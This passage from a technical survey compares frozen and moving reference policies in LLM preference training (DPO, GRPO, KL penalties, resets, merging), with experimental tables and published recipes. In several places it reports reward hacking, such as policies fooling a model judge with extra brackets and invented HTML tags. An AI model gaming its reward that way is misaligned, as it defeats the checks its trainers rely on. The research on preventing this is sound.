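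The theory treats each response as a single unit, which leaves out the difficulties of long token sequences. More importantly, it assumes that the reward is correct, so it ignores reward exploitation. In the calculation above, the total budget is T/β = 249, compared with 10 for a frozen reference at β = 0.1. If the judge overrates a response by 0.1 points, exact rounds with that budget would multiply the response's odds by exp(24.9), or about 65 billion. A frozen reference would also need a large budget to get so close to the maximum reward, so the danger comes as much from aiming that close to the maximum as from resetting the reference.

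A trainer who doesn't trust the reward that far can keep the anchor and protect coverage by sampling from the starting model. In the example, that model still gives the best response once in six samples, even if the trained policy has collapsed badly. Huang and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on the best of the starting model's own samples has a comparable guarantee on the number of samples needed.

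### Pairs on which DPO stops learning early

DPO has a related problem with pairs in which the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call the result "premature satisfaction". In terms of log probabilities, the weight that DPO gives a pair is:

weight = σ(−β · (m − m_ref))

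Here m is the policy's log probability for the preferred response minus its log probability for the rejected one, and m_ref is the same margin under the reference. In their example, β = 1, m_ref = −3 and m = −1. The policy has improved on the reference by 2 nats, so the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one.

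At β = 0.1, the same margins would give a weight of 0.45, so the problem arises only with much larger margins. Whole responses can have such margins because their log probabilities add up over many tokens. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, where the preferred answer has almost no probability under a frozen reference. Suppose m_ref is −60 and training has raised m to −20. At β = 0.1 the weight is only 0.018, although the policy is still about 500 million times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one. Replacing the reference at that point would return the weight to 0.5. Li, Yan and colleagues replace it between stages of training on increasingly difficult pairs, for models that answer questions about images. In their tests, this reduced false descriptions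 mainly when the pairs ran from easy to hard.

A better reference doesn't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues measured margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, under three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even the version that had already had preference training gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Their fix, HyPO, replaces m_ref with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example with β = 1, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. HyPO scored higher than DPO on two instruction-following benchmarks, with an average relative gain of 41.2%. The experiments used fixed datasets, so they didn't test repeated rounds of on-policy sampling.

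Whether DPO stops too early is debatable. If raters prefer a response 73% of the time and β = 1, the closed-form solution raises the margin by 1, from the reference model's −3 to −2. A policy at −1 is already past that target. DPO stops too early only if the goal is to make every preferred response more likely than its rival, which the penalised objective does not require.

That goal can also be a poor one, because longer texts generally have lower probabilities. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by about 1 nat, its margin is about −100 even under a good model. Differences in length may explain many of the 45% of pairs that the reference seems to rank wrongly. DPO cancels this effect by subtracting m_ref, but HyPO leaves it in for those pairs. HyPO also stops measuring their distance from the starting model, which weakens the limit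 on drift. Yuan and colleagues keep the reference for the remaining pairs because they think it adds stability that reference-free methods lack.

### Inherited limits and preference collapse

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that the reference model can set an upper limit on what DPO achieves. They found that DPO was sensitive to the penalty strength and that a stronger reference helped only if it was similar to the model being trained. This is probably because dissimilar models assign very different probabilities to the same text, so the implicit rewards are far from zero before training begins. Liu and colleagues still argue for keeping a reference, because DPO did better than related objectives in their controlled comparison.

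Li, Lan and Qi (2025) argue in *InSPO* that a truly optimal policy should depend only on human preferences. They prove that the policy that DPO and similar methods treat as optimal can change with the reference, even if those preferences stay the same. Their alternative shows the model the competing response during training, and they prove that the ideal policy of this type doesn't depend on the reference. That proof doesn't cover the deployed model, which has to answer without seeing a competing response.

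A policy's dependence on the reference matters most when people disagree and the policy should reflect more than one view. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* examines this problem.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces a bias to KL regularisation and calls its extreme form preference collapse, in which minority preferences almost disappear from the policy's output. The closed-form solution shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. A policy that matched them would give B 40% of the time. The table shows B's share if every round is solved exactly.

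| Starting share of B | Frozen reference, β = 1 | Frozen reference, β = 0.1 | Replaced reference, β = 0.1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.7% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.2% | 0.00006% |

B's share depends mainly on the starting model when the penalty is strong, and the majority's preference overwhelms the minority's when the penalty is weak. The policy matches the raters only when β = 1 and the starting model is evenly split. Replacing the reference removes the dependence on the starting model by making the majority's preference much more dominant, so a frozen reference is the better choice for keeping minority answers in use.

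The paper proposes a different regulariser, intended to make the policy match the raters' preferences. In this two-response case, an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 would do so, just as an evenly split starting model does at β = 1. An entropy bonus alone is not enough for real text, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 strings of 200 tokens, and a reward advantage of 20 points would raise the odds of a fluent answer against any one gibberish string by a factor of only about 500 million. The starting model's probabilities carry its biases, but they also contain information about which strings are language.

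## What happens when frozen and moving references are compared directly?

Few experiments change only the reference policy, and in most of those that come closest, moving it works better than freezing it. But the advantage ranges from nothing to 16 percentage points, and a frozen reference sometimes does better. The experiments also move the reference in different ways, with some replacing it every round and others resetting it every few hundred steps or averaging it with earlier versions.

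### Mathematics with checked answers

Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, to solve math problems using a Python interpreter. Each of three rounds used about 20,000 new problems, with 30 attempts at each. A program checked the final answers, and each preference pair combined one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same problem. The researchers then applied a version of DPO that leaves out the interpreter's output, because the model didn't write it.

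The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MATH (competition math problems). The total budget is again the multiplier on the reward after exact rounds.

| | Total budget | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| After round 1, β = 0.1 | 10 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Frozen reference, three rounds, β = 0.1 | 10 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Replaced reference, three rounds, β = 0.5 | 6 | 82.8% | 49.7% |
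| Replaced reference, three rounds, β = 0.1 | 30 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Replaced reference, three rounds, β = 0.01 | 300 | 81.7% | 50.1% |

At β = 0.1, the run that replaced its reference scored 4.0 points higher on GSM8K and 3.2 points higher on MATH than the run that kept it frozen. The two runs are identical through round 1, and the frozen run finished slightly below its scores from that round. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the frozen run clearly gained little from its last two rounds, as the closed-form solution predicts.

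A larger budget doesn't fully explain the advantage of replacement. At β = 0.5, the run with a replaced reference had a smaller budget than the frozen run and still scored higher on both tests. The budgets are only a rough guide, though, because DPO's fitted rewards have no upper limit when a correct answer always beats an incorrect one, as it does in this data. Replacement also restores the full weight of pairs in later rounds, which may have helped. The experiments covered three penalty strengths with a replaced reference but only one with a frozen reference, so a weaker penalty on the frozen run might have narrowed the gap.

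Xiong and colleagues suspect that replacing the reference worked well because a check of the final answer is more accurate than a typical chat reward. The check still passed some flawed attempts, in which the model wrote faulty code, ignored the error and gave the right answer from memory, so the researchers filtered these out.

The model's attempts quickly became less varied during training. The share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, which by itself reduces variety, but the researchers also attribute the loss to the moving reference. To counter this, they drew 10 of every 30 attempts from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the latest model, accuracy on MATH stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5% instead of 51.2%. With the weakest penalty, β = 0.01, the model did best after one round, but then lost variety and gained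 less in later rounds.

### Moving the reference on a fixed dataset

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the hard and soft updates described earlier, in a method they call Trust Region DPO. They used fixed datasets, so these experiments test a moving reference without on-policy sampling.

They trained Pythia models of three sizes on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model with an ordinary DPO model of the same size on 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Soft updates used α = 0.6, and hard updates reset the reference every 512 steps.

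| Model size | Soft, dialogue | Soft, summaries | Hard, dialogue | Hard, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | +10.0 | +4.6 | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| 6.9 billion | −5.6 | −7.8 | +2.2 | +8.4 |
| 12 billion | +4.0 | −1.2 | +5.2 | −3.6 |

The moving reference was ahead in 8 of the 12 comparisons, by 2 points on average. With 500 prompts, a margin below about 8 points could easily be chance. The researchers had also explored the update settings on the smallest model, the only size with four positive margins. Hard updates looked better with two related losses, IPO and KTO (KTO learns from answers rated good or bad one at a time). With those losses, they were ahead in 10 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 16.6 points.

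The gains on Llama 3 8B were larger. With hard updates, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.7%, against 18.2% for ordinary DPO. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from another paper whose set-up they had copied, so other differences in training may have contributed. When training started from a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions well, the gain was smaller, from 40.3% to 42.8%.

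Their most informative experiment compares answer quality at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They trained Pythia 2.8B with several penalty strengths and had GPT-4 score each policy's answers to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL, frozen and moving references gave similar scores. As KL increased, ordinary DPO, which uses a frozen reference, got worse earlier, while the moving reference reached a higher peak. A gap at equal KL can only come from inexact training. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO shifted probability onto responses that never appeared in the data, and moving the reference prevented this.

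The soft update barely anchors the policy. At α = 0.6, the reference trails the policy by less than one training step on average. The two are almost identical, so implicit rewards stay near zero and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5. The learning rate and number of steps then determine how far the policy moves.

A slower average seems to make less difference. *TUR-DPO* compares a frozen reference with an exponential moving average on five tasks, using 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and a DPO loss that gives uncertain comparisons less weight. The moving average consistently but modestly improved stability and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). This was a real test of a moving reference, because the average trails the policy by only about 200 steps, and after 2,000 steps the starting model makes up about 0.004% of it.

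### Resets during reinforcement learning

Ackermann and colleagues measured the largest gains and did the most to find out why resets help. Their main task was summarising Reddit posts. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, which they used to train a proxy reward model for each policy.

They trained the policies with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Shenfeld and colleagues used. One version kept the starting model as the reference, and the other normally reset the reference every 200 steps. They also ran DPO with and without resets. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the reference summary in the dataset.

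| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, frozen reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, reference resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, frozen reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B. They added nothing for Qwen 1.5B, which already won 82.5% of comparisons when trained with a frozen reference. Pythia 1B with resets beat Pythia 2.8B without them.

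Resets changed DPO's win rate by less than 2 points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the change is small because resets can help a policy avoid the errors of a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't have. The result is in line with the small average margin that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured for DPO on Pythia models, but not with their much larger gains on Llama 3.

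### Does a weaker penalty give the same result?

Running t exact stages at penalty strength β is equivalent to running one stage at β/t, so resets could be just an elaborate way of weakening the penalty. Researchers proposed resets for reasoning models for a related reason, after the KL term had started to dominate the reward in long runs. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker penalty would work as well as resets.

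The first experiments trained Pythia 1B with a frozen reference at a range of penalty strengths. None of these runs matched the gold reward achieved by resetting the reference.

A closer comparison paired a frozen reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. Five stages at 0.3 have the same total budget as one at 0.06. The two runs had similar proxy rewards at step 1,200, roughly where the theory says they should meet, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. (The match is approximate, because by step 1,200 the run with resets had finished a sixth stage, which makes its budget 20% larger.)

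They also tried lowering the penalty strength to β/i in stage i while keeping the starting model as the reference. Each stage then had the same ideal target as the corresponding stage with resets. This schedule did clearly better than a constant penalty but still did worse than resets.

So two runs with the same ideal target can produce policies of different quality, because the path training takes also affects the result. Ackermann and colleagues think that after a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near the good region that the previous stage found. A declining penalty measured from the starting model doesn't, because it penalizes all policies at the same distance from that model equally, even those far from the latest policy.

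Under that explanation, the benefit comes from keeping each update small, which doesn't require giving up the frozen reference. A trainer could combine the declining penalty with a second penalty for distance from the policy at the start of the stage, much as INPO uses two distances. If this worked as well as resets, it would support the explanation, but the experiments didn't test this combination.

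### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues give a more specific reason why the path matters. An optimum is sharp if a small change to the policy's weights greatly lowers its proxy reward, and flat if it doesn't. They argue that reward hacking often means finding a sharp peak in the proxy reward, and that resets lead to flatter optima, where the reward model is more accurate.

To check this, they tracked several quantities while training Pythia 1B with resets. One was the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the proxy reward responds to small changes in the weights. Another was sharpness, which they estimated as the largest drop in proxy reward across 32 random changes to the weights. They also used the gold model to label pairs of the current policy's responses, and computed the reward model's loss on those pairs.

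After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell. The next stage therefore began from a policy whose outputs the reward model could score more accurately.

Their theory gives one reason to expect this. Suppose two responses are so similar that their true rewards can differ by at most D, but their proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than D. The proxy must be wrong about such a pair. If the policy produces such pairs with probability P, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least:

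2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

With D = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022 nats. Under the theory's assumptions, flatter optima make these pairs rarer, which removes one source of error.

A policy can still exploit some reward model errors at a flat optimum. One example is a length bias that smoothly adds a little reward for every extra word. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy reward may have flat but incorrect optima, where a low gradient norm would be misleading. Their proof also assumes a Gaussian policy that chooses continuous actions, whereas text is discrete and the distance between two responses is hard to define.

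If the explanation is right, frequent resets would lose the benefit, because the gradient norm falls only late in a stage. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer stages did give more gold reward at a given KL, but the researchers usually used 200 steps per stage because 400 took too much compute. Frequent resets worked better in Huang and colleagues' coverage-collapse example, but the reward there was correct, so the policy had no errors to exploit.

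The researchers also dropped the KL penalty and penalised the gradient norm directly. This often worked well, and a strong gradient penalty reduced the reward model's loss below its initial value, which neither kind of KL penalty did. These results support the link between flatness and accuracy, but they don't establish that flatness is why resets work. In an ablation on summarisation with Pythia 1B, the direct penalty scored at most 58.4%, while resets had reached 78.1% and a frozen reference 62.2%. That ablation used a single run per setting and may have involved less training or tuning. Still, if resets worked mainly by reducing the gradient norm, penalising it directly should have produced a score closer to theirs.

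### Where resets stopped helping

On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, resets lost most of their advantage. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the pairs used to train the reward models and later judged the policies against reference answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, each time with a new fine-tuned model and reward model.

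| | 0.5B | 1.5B, first run | 1.5B, second run | 1.5B, third run | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 16.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no reference | 18.5% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 59.2% |

Over the three runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the frozen reference averaged 30.4% and resets averaged 30.6%. Resets did best in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model. This fits the idea that a moving reference relies more heavily on the proxy, but it is hard to reconcile with the summarisation results, where resets helped the weaker models most.

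When the pipeline was repeated, the frozen reference's score varied by 13 points and the resets' score by 20. Those ranges are far larger than any difference between the two methods in this table, and about as large as the biggest gains on summarisation, where only one result per model was reported.

The 3-billion-parameter comparison, which the frozen reference won by 3.6 points, may not have tested resets fairly. Training lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, which protects every method from late overoptimization and so hides one of the main benefits of a frozen reference. Both kinds of reference still helped, since training the same model without any penalty reached only 44.2%.

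Another experiment in the same paper compares a frozen reference with no reference. The researchers trained two Qwen models on GSM8K, using either a program that checked the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that graded it with access to the correct answer.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Model judge, 0.5B | Model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
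| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Frozen reference | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When a program graded the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a model judged them, the larger model lost almost all its ability to answer correctly if trained without the penalty. Policies trained this way learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Penalising drift from a frozen reference prevented the worst of this, though the researchers hadn't tuned the penalty's strength for these tasks. No run reset the reference, so the experiment doesn't show whether a moving reference would have protected the model as well as the frozen one did.

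### Averaging past checkpoints

A trainer can also build the reference from several earlier policies. *TPMM-DPO* describes three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, with a reward model labelling new responses each round. The baseline replaces the reference with the latest policy. The proposed method merges the weights of all the policies so far, including the starting model, in learned proportions. *TPMM-DPO* also deliberately reverses some of the labels to test how well each method handles labelling errors. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

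| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced reference, round 1 | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| Replaced reference, round 2 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| Replaced reference, round 3 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Merged reference, round 3 | 70.8% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 46.4% |

Replacing the reference improved the model in every round when the labels were clean. When 70% of the labels were reversed, most comparisons favoured the worse response and the model got steadily worse, as the accumulation formula predicts.

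The results with 10% of labels reversed are harder to explain. Most labels were still correct, so exact rounds would have kept improving the model. Instead, the win rate fell by 1.8 points in the third round. A drop that small could be chance on 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. One possible cause is that the model overfit to the reversed labels in its training set of 12,000 prompts.

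Merging helped by 6.9 points even when no labels were reversed, so resistance to noise can't be the only reason it works. It may also help by limiting distance. Suppose the reference is a plain average of all earlier policies, and that averaging weights has roughly the same effect as averaging log probabilities. The total budget after t rounds is then:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)/β

At β = 0.1, a plain average has a budget of 18 after three rounds, compared with 10 for a frozen reference and 30 for one replaced each round. After 100 rounds, the budgets are 52, 10 and 1,000. The plain average sets no fixed limit on the policy's movement, but slows it further each round. With 10% of labels reversed, the plain average scored 63.7% in the third round, compared with 68.4% for the learned weights.

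The experiments did not include a run with a frozen reference. They show that merging beats replacement over three rounds in this setting, but a frozen reference might also have avoided the late decline, without the need to store old policies and learn how to combine them.

### How far do these results carry?

In all of these experiments, feedback on new responses during training came from programs or models, not people. In the summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the same gold model labelled the training data and judged the results, so any bias in that model counts as quality. If it overrates a certain style, a policy that moves far towards that style scores higher, even if human readers would like it less. This could make a moving reference look safer than it would be when the training feedback comes from a judge with biases people don't share.

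The experiments were also short. Xiong et al. and *TPMM-DPO* both stopped after three rounds, and a 1,500-step run with a reset every 200 steps has only seven resets. Harm from accumulation can take longer than that to appear. In the earlier three-response example, if β = 5 and the trainer replaces the reference every round, true reward rises until about the eighth round and then falls, so a three-round trial would show only improvement.

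Most of the comparisons don't match the policies' distance from the starting model, so a moving reference may score higher only because it lets the policy move further. Gorbatovski et al. and Ackermann et al. avoid this problem by plotting quality against KL, and their plots are the best evidence that moving the reference can improve a policy at a given distance. That evidence comes from Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, and no model in any of these experiments had more than 12 billion.

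Xiong and colleagues expected a model to do better on the training task when its reference was replaced, and to keep more of its other abilities when the reference was frozen. They compared the two only on GSM8K and MATH, which tested performance on the training task but not whether a frozen reference preserves other abilities.

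## What do published training recipes do with the reference?

Some developers who publish their training recipes freeze the reference, some reset it, some measure distance only from the latest policy, and others train without a KL term. Huang and colleagues observe that the recipes for leading open models show little consensus even on which objective to optimise. Developers usually give a reason for how they handle the reference but rarely test the choice separately, so their reports are better evidence of what developers do than of what works.

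### Frozen references

The classic recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and Anthropic for early versions of Claude, scores responses with a learned reward model and penalises distance from the frozen starting model. Dong and colleagues say they keep this penalty in iterative training because the Bradley-Terry model is imperfect. On that view, the penalty compensates for a flaw in the reward model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, instead freezes the reference "to preserve base capabilities". Its reference is the model from an earlier training stage, so freezing it also protects what the model learned in that stage.

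With a frozen reference, the KL penalty can become large when responses get long. Suppose training has moved the policy by 0.01 nats per token. A 200-token answer is then 2 nats from the reference, which lowers the reward by 0.2 points at β = 0.1. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same drift adds up to 100 nats and lowers the reward by 10 points, while a correct answer might add only 1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) raises this concern about PPO, where a penalty that adds up over tokens may discourage long responses.

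### Resets in long runs

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Fixed rules checked each answer and its format. The recipe used GRPO with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so it went through 26 references.

DeepSeek says it replaces the reference periodically because a policy can diverge far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and replacement balances exploration against stability. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the experiment that accompanies the explanation compares GRPO with PPO, so it doesn't show how much the replacements contributed.

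DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model, also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, the same length as one interval between reference replacements, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The recipe limits exploitation of the learned rewards by training on them only briefly, whereas classic RLHF relies on a frozen reference.

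Clipping does little to keep the updates small in the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1. An output's probability can rise to 11 times its old value before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, compared with 1.2 times in standard PPO. DeepSeek found that tighter clipping hurt performance. The low learning rate and the single pass over each batch probably do more to limit each step.

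NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) resets the reference for a related reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. ProRL resets the optimiser at the same time, which clears its running averages of past gradients.

In *Scaling Up RL*, a follow-up from July 2025, the NVIDIA team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning, with β = 0.0001 and rewards computed by programs. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or levelled off, or when KL suddenly rose, rather than on a fixed schedule.

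| Run | What the team changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started with an 8,000-token limit | Scores rose, then fell near the end |
| 2 | Reset the reference and optimiser | Scores rose again, with little change in length |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses began to repeat and not end |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that didn't end properly | Responses became shorter and gains levelled off |
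| 6 and 7 | Reset twice and doubled the responses per prompt to 32 | Scores and length rose |
| 8 | Raised the limit to 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 responses | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Run 2 is the most informative because the other settings stayed the same. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. This is evidence for resetting something, but clearing the optimiser alone might have been enough. The validation set also included parts of the benchmarks that the team used for the final evaluation, so the timing of the resets may have slightly inflated the results.

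### How can such a small penalty matter?

At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats costs only 0.01 points, so it is hard to see how the KL term could dominate. The way these recipes estimate it may be part of the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and the NVIDIA model both use the following penalty for a sampled output y:

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y)

This equals KL(π ‖ π_ref) when averaged over the policy's own samples. But the trainer treats those samples as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two policies swapped.

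Suppose training has cut an output's probability from 50% to 0.1%, so that ρ = 500. Whenever the policy samples this output, the penalty pushes its probability back up with a weight of ρ − 1, or 499, whereas the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) would use a weight of log ρ, or 6.2. A few outputs whose probability has fallen this far can therefore cause large, erratic updates. But at β = 0.0001, ρ has to reach about 10,000 before the penalty pushes as strongly as an advantage of 1, and resetting the reference to the current policy returns every ρ to 1.

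*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term but corrects the estimator. It multiplies the penalty by the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, which gives the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The correction should make training steadier, but it may also make the model forget more. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(π_0 ‖ π) was the best predictor of forgetting, and the uncorrected estimator penalises that divergence when the reference is frozen.

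DeepSeek-V3.2 controls the size of updates separately. Training skips a poorly scored response if the current policy has moved too far, on that response, from the policy that generated it.

### Measuring from the latest policy

Moonshot AI's Kimi models have no frozen reference in their main reinforcement learning objective. In the method that the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) takes over from Kimi K1.5, the previous policy π_old writes several responses to each problem. The new policy then minimises the average of:

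(r(y) − r̄ − τ · log(π(y)/π_old(y)))²

Here r̄ is the average reward of those responses, and τ plays the role of β. According to the report, τ promotes stable learning. The loss for a response is zero when its log-ratio equals (r(y) − r̄)/τ. This is the closed-form solution with π_old as the reference, except that r̄ replaces the term containing Z. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the method as an implicit form of reference resets.

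The substitution matters, though. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) says the method is "not simply doing KL regularization with a moving anchor" and explains that the method's updates are more cautious when the model solves only a small share of problems.

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and τ = 0.1. If 1% of the old policy's answers are correct, an exact KL-penalised step would raise that to 99.6%. The Kimi loss instead has a target at which correct answers become about 20,000 times as likely. That is impossible from 1%, and minimising the loss raises accuracy only to 26%. A second round brings it to 95%. Starting from 50%, one round reaches 99.7%, close to the 99.995% of the exact step. The method therefore limits the update most when correct answers are rare, which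 is when a few lucky successes would otherwise have the most influence.

Kimi K2's training objective includes an extra loss for imitating hand-selected, high-quality examples, which the team added to prevent forgetting and overfitting to the training tasks. Separate terms therefore serve the two purposes of a reference, and the team can adjust each without affecting the other.

Unlike a frozen reference, fixed examples don't limit how common an overrated response can become. That matters for creative writing and other subjective tasks, where Kimi K2 acts as its own critic, ranking its responses against written criteria. The team keeps retraining the critic on problems with checkable answers so that its standards keep up with the policy. If the critic still favours some flaw, the objective doesn't penalise the policy's cumulative movement towards it.

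*Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's 2026 model of that name, describes a further change, in which reinforcement learning first produces nine expert models for different domains and levels of effort. A single model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, which means it writes responses and learns to match the probabilities the experts assign to those responses. In this last stage, training pulls the model towards the fixed experts.

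### Training without a KL term

Other developers leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers, as Zhipu AI did for GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several other projects that improved performance this way. It adds that interest in the ordinary KL penalty has centred on tasks without checkable answers, where reward hacking is a risk.

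In their own experiments, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters trained stably on mathematics for 500 to 1,000 steps with no penalty. Among runs with a penalty, those with a weaker one did better. But the reference in those runs was a sharpened version of the starting model, and training towards that target was itself unstable, so the trend is not a fair test of an ordinary frozen reference.

Dropping the KL term removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it doesn't remove every limit on movement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that methods without the term rely on clipping and careful prompt selection, among other things, to stay stable. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason with tools, sets β to zero for up to 1,000 steps but still limits how far each update can change probabilities.

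The NVIDIA team think that dropping the KL penalty suits base models that haven't had supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model already reasoned coherently, and in their tests a small penalty helped to prevent entropy collapse. Looser clipping for outputs whose probability was rising also helped, even without a KL term. *DeepTool* drops the penalty although it also starts from a fine-tuned model, so other developers don't consistently follow NVIDIA's distinction.

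### Rules between freezing and replacing

A trainer can update the reference when the policy has moved too far from it. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, train in stages from easy pairs to hard ones. They keep a running estimate of the KL divergence over the last 100 batches and check it every 100 steps. If it exceeds 0.05 nats, they replace the reference with the current policy and reset the estimate to zero.

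On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 gave win rates of 40.1%, 41.2% and 39.2%. That comparison had no frozen reference. The closest substitute is a control with the same staged training but randomly ordered pairs. It scored 34.5%, against 35.2% for ordinary DPO, so the gains seem to come from the order of the pairs rather than the resets.

This rule can fail in two ways. It measures only the distance since the last reset, so small moves in a consistent direction can add up to a large drift. The estimate may also be wrong. The formula requires the policy's own responses, but Li and colleagues reuse log probabilities from the DPO loss, which are for responses in the dataset. If training makes both responses in each pair less likely, the estimate is negative and no reset happens, however far the policy has moved.

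Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, watch the quality of the output instead:

1. The policy writes a response.
2. The frozen starting model reads it and writes a version with as few corrections as possible.
3. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the policy learns to imitate it. Otherwise the trainer discards it.

They tested this on dialogue and programming with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With an ordinary frozen reference, KL and reward levelled off early. With no constraint, the policy eventually collapsed. With the refiner, the reward kept rising. For dialogue, however, the reward came from a reward model. If a response exploits an error in that model, correcting the response will lower its score and step 3 will discard the correction, so the rule guards against incoherent text better than against reward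 hacking.

Elastic Reset, introduced by Noukhovitch and colleagues in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), periodically moves the policy itself back toward the starting model. The method keeps an exponential moving average of the policy's weights during training. At set intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, then resets the average to the starting model.

The timing of resets here depends only on the number of steps, so the interval has to suit the speed of the average. Suppose the average keeps 99.5% of its old value at each step and the policy's weights move at a constant speed in one direction. With a reset every 100 steps, the policy after each reset is at most about 36 steps' worth of movement from its initial weights, however many cycles it goes through. With a reset every 1,000 steps, that limit is about 120,000 steps' worth, which is no protection in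 practice. A short interval, however, discards most of what the policy has learned.

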